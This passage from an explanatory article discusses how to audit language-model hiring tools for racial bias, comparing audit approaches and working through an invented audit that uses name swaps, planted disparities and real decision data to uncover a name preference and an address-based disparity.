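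Casper and colleagues think a rigorous audit requires more than querying a model and checking its outputs. Auditors can't try every possible input, and they can't tell whether a fair result came from the model or from a filter added around it. The researchers want auditors to be able to examine the model's internal states, retrain it and read about its development. To protect its trade secrets, the company could let auditors run these analyses on its own system without letting them copy the model.

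The two positions are compatible, since Cen and Alur accept that black-box access is sometimes not enough. They suggest treating the audit as a hypothesis test to decide what else is needed. The starting assumption works like a legal presumption, so whoever disputes it must supply the evidence. Suppose an auditor swaps names on 200 resumes and finds no significant gap. The vendor passes if the law presumes that the model is fair, but fails if it has to prove that the model is fair, because a test that small can't rule out a substantial gap.

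Tripathy and Buckmann propose "dual-layer testing", which combines name swaps with tests of internal representations. Zhao and colleagues want auditors to examine every stage of a decision, including requests for further investigation. Tang and colleagues prefer observing behaviour to scoring answers to test questions. In 8 million simulated conversations, they measured whether a model's willingness to change its mind depended on the identity assigned to it or to its partner. None of these conversations involved a real employer, whereas New York City's audits normally use records of real applicants. Roy and colleagues add that an audit applies to a particular setup and can become outdated if the model, prompt or screening rules change.

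Auditors of hiring and lending models should base their verdict on tests of the deployed system and records of its real decisions. Tests of a model's internal states can add to this evidence, but many employers use commercial models whose internal states they can't see.

A single pass or fail result can hide how much it depends on the auditor's choices. Wilson and colleagues propose an "AI Risk Report Card" with separate entries for the severity of the harm, the variability of the estimate and the strength of the underlying knowledge. In their example, 55% of GritLM's screening scenarios failed at the usual threshold of 0.8, but only 21% failed at 0.666, the point at which a gap in a shortlist of 50 becomes statistically significant. Nobody has tested whether the card helps readers make better decisions.

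### What should the auditor conclude?

The table assumes that the auditor asked about a specific rule, such as whether identical applications should get the same decision under any name.

| Model's statement | Its decisions | Conclusion | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The name should not matter | No gap | No bias larger than the test could detect, under the conditions tested | Try other realistic prompts and monitor real decisions |
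| The name should not matter | Systematic gap | The model is biased, and its statement is no excuse | Find the cause, fix it and repeat the test |
| The name may matter | No gap | The decisions pass, but the statement is a warning | Test the situations in which the model says the name should matter |
| The name may matter | Systematic gap | The model is biased, and may be following its stated view | Check the prompt for the source of that view, change it and repeat the test |

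### A worked example

Vohra and Ravikiran recommend that an audit use several question formats, include a planted disparity, and check that the groups being compared have equally strong applications. The following invented audit does all three and adds data from real applicants.

A delivery company uses a language model to decide whom to interview. The model reads the application, a job description and a page about the company, then answers yes or no. The auditor first asks it whether two applications that differ only in the name should get the same decision. The auditor words the question 20 ways and asks each version five times. The model could answer "it depends", but it answers yes 97 times out of 100.

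The auditor then submits 4,000 past applications twice each, once with a White-associated name and once with a Black-associated one, using the company's own prompt. The model advances only the White-named applicant in 130 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 250. The gap is (250 − 130) / 4,000, or 3.0 percentage points in favour of Black names. The model advances 32% of White-named and 35% of Black-named applicants, an impact ratio of 0.91, so it passes the four-fifths rule even though it treats otherwise identical applications differently.

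To check whether the test can detect a smaller gap, the auditor creates one of known size. Removing a required qualification lowers an applicant's chance of advancing from 33% to 3%, which also shows that qualifications affect the model's decisions. The auditor creates 4,000 pairs of resumes in which both names are White-associated and removes the qualification from one resume in 5% of the pairs. This should produce a gap of 5% of 30 points, or 1.5 points. The test measures a gap of 1.4 points, with a 95% range of 0.6 to 2.2.

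The auditor also tries two formats that the company doesn't use, and plants a disparity in each.

| Format | Result for Black names | 95% range | Planted disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, as deployed | 3.0 percentage points higher | 2.0 to 4.0 | Detected |
| Score out of 100 | 0.6 points higher | 0.3 to 0.9 | Detected |
| Ranking in groups of four | 0.02 positions higher | −0.13 to 0.17 | Missed |

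The scores support the main result. The ranking test is inconclusive because it also missed a disparity the auditor knew was there. The company would need a larger test before it started ranking applicants.

Next, the auditor examines the model's past decisions on applicants who said they were Black or White.

| Position | White applicants advanced | Black applicants advanced | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
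| Warehouse worker | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 336 of 800 (42%) | 0.95 |
| Dispatcher | 180 of 600 (30%) | 84 of 400 (21%) | 0.70 |
| Shift supervisor | 80 of 400 (20%) | 57 of 300 (19%) | 0.95 |
| All positions | 660 of 2,000 (33%) | 477 of 1,500 (31.8%) | 0.96 |

The model favours Black names, yet Black applicants do worse when they apply to be dispatchers. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 500 times, so something else in the dispatcher applications must outweigh the advantage of the name. The auditor removes one detail at a time and finds that the home address has the largest effect.

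| Dispatcher applications | White applicants advanced | Black applicants advanced | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As submitted | 30% | 21% | 0.70 |
| Names removed | 31% | 19% | 0.61 |
| Names and addresses removed | 30% | 27% | 0.90 |

The preference for Black names had offset part of the harm caused by the addresses. If the company had relied on the name-swap test and removed only the names, it would have widened the dispatcher gap.

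The auditor should report both problems and not let one offset the other. The model treats identical applications differently depending on the applicant's name, contrary to its stated principle, and a rejected White applicant might have a disparate treatment claim. It also marks down dispatcher applicants because of where they live, which mostly harms Black applicants. Unless the job requires people to live nearby, this may be disparate impact. The model's endorsement of equal treatment and the overall ratio of 0.96 don't change these findings.

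The company should stop giving applicants' names and addresses to the model. It should then repeat the audit on new applications, because the auditor chose this remedy by studying the old ones. After that, it should check the ratios for each position regularly and repeat the name-swap test whenever it changes the model or the prompt.
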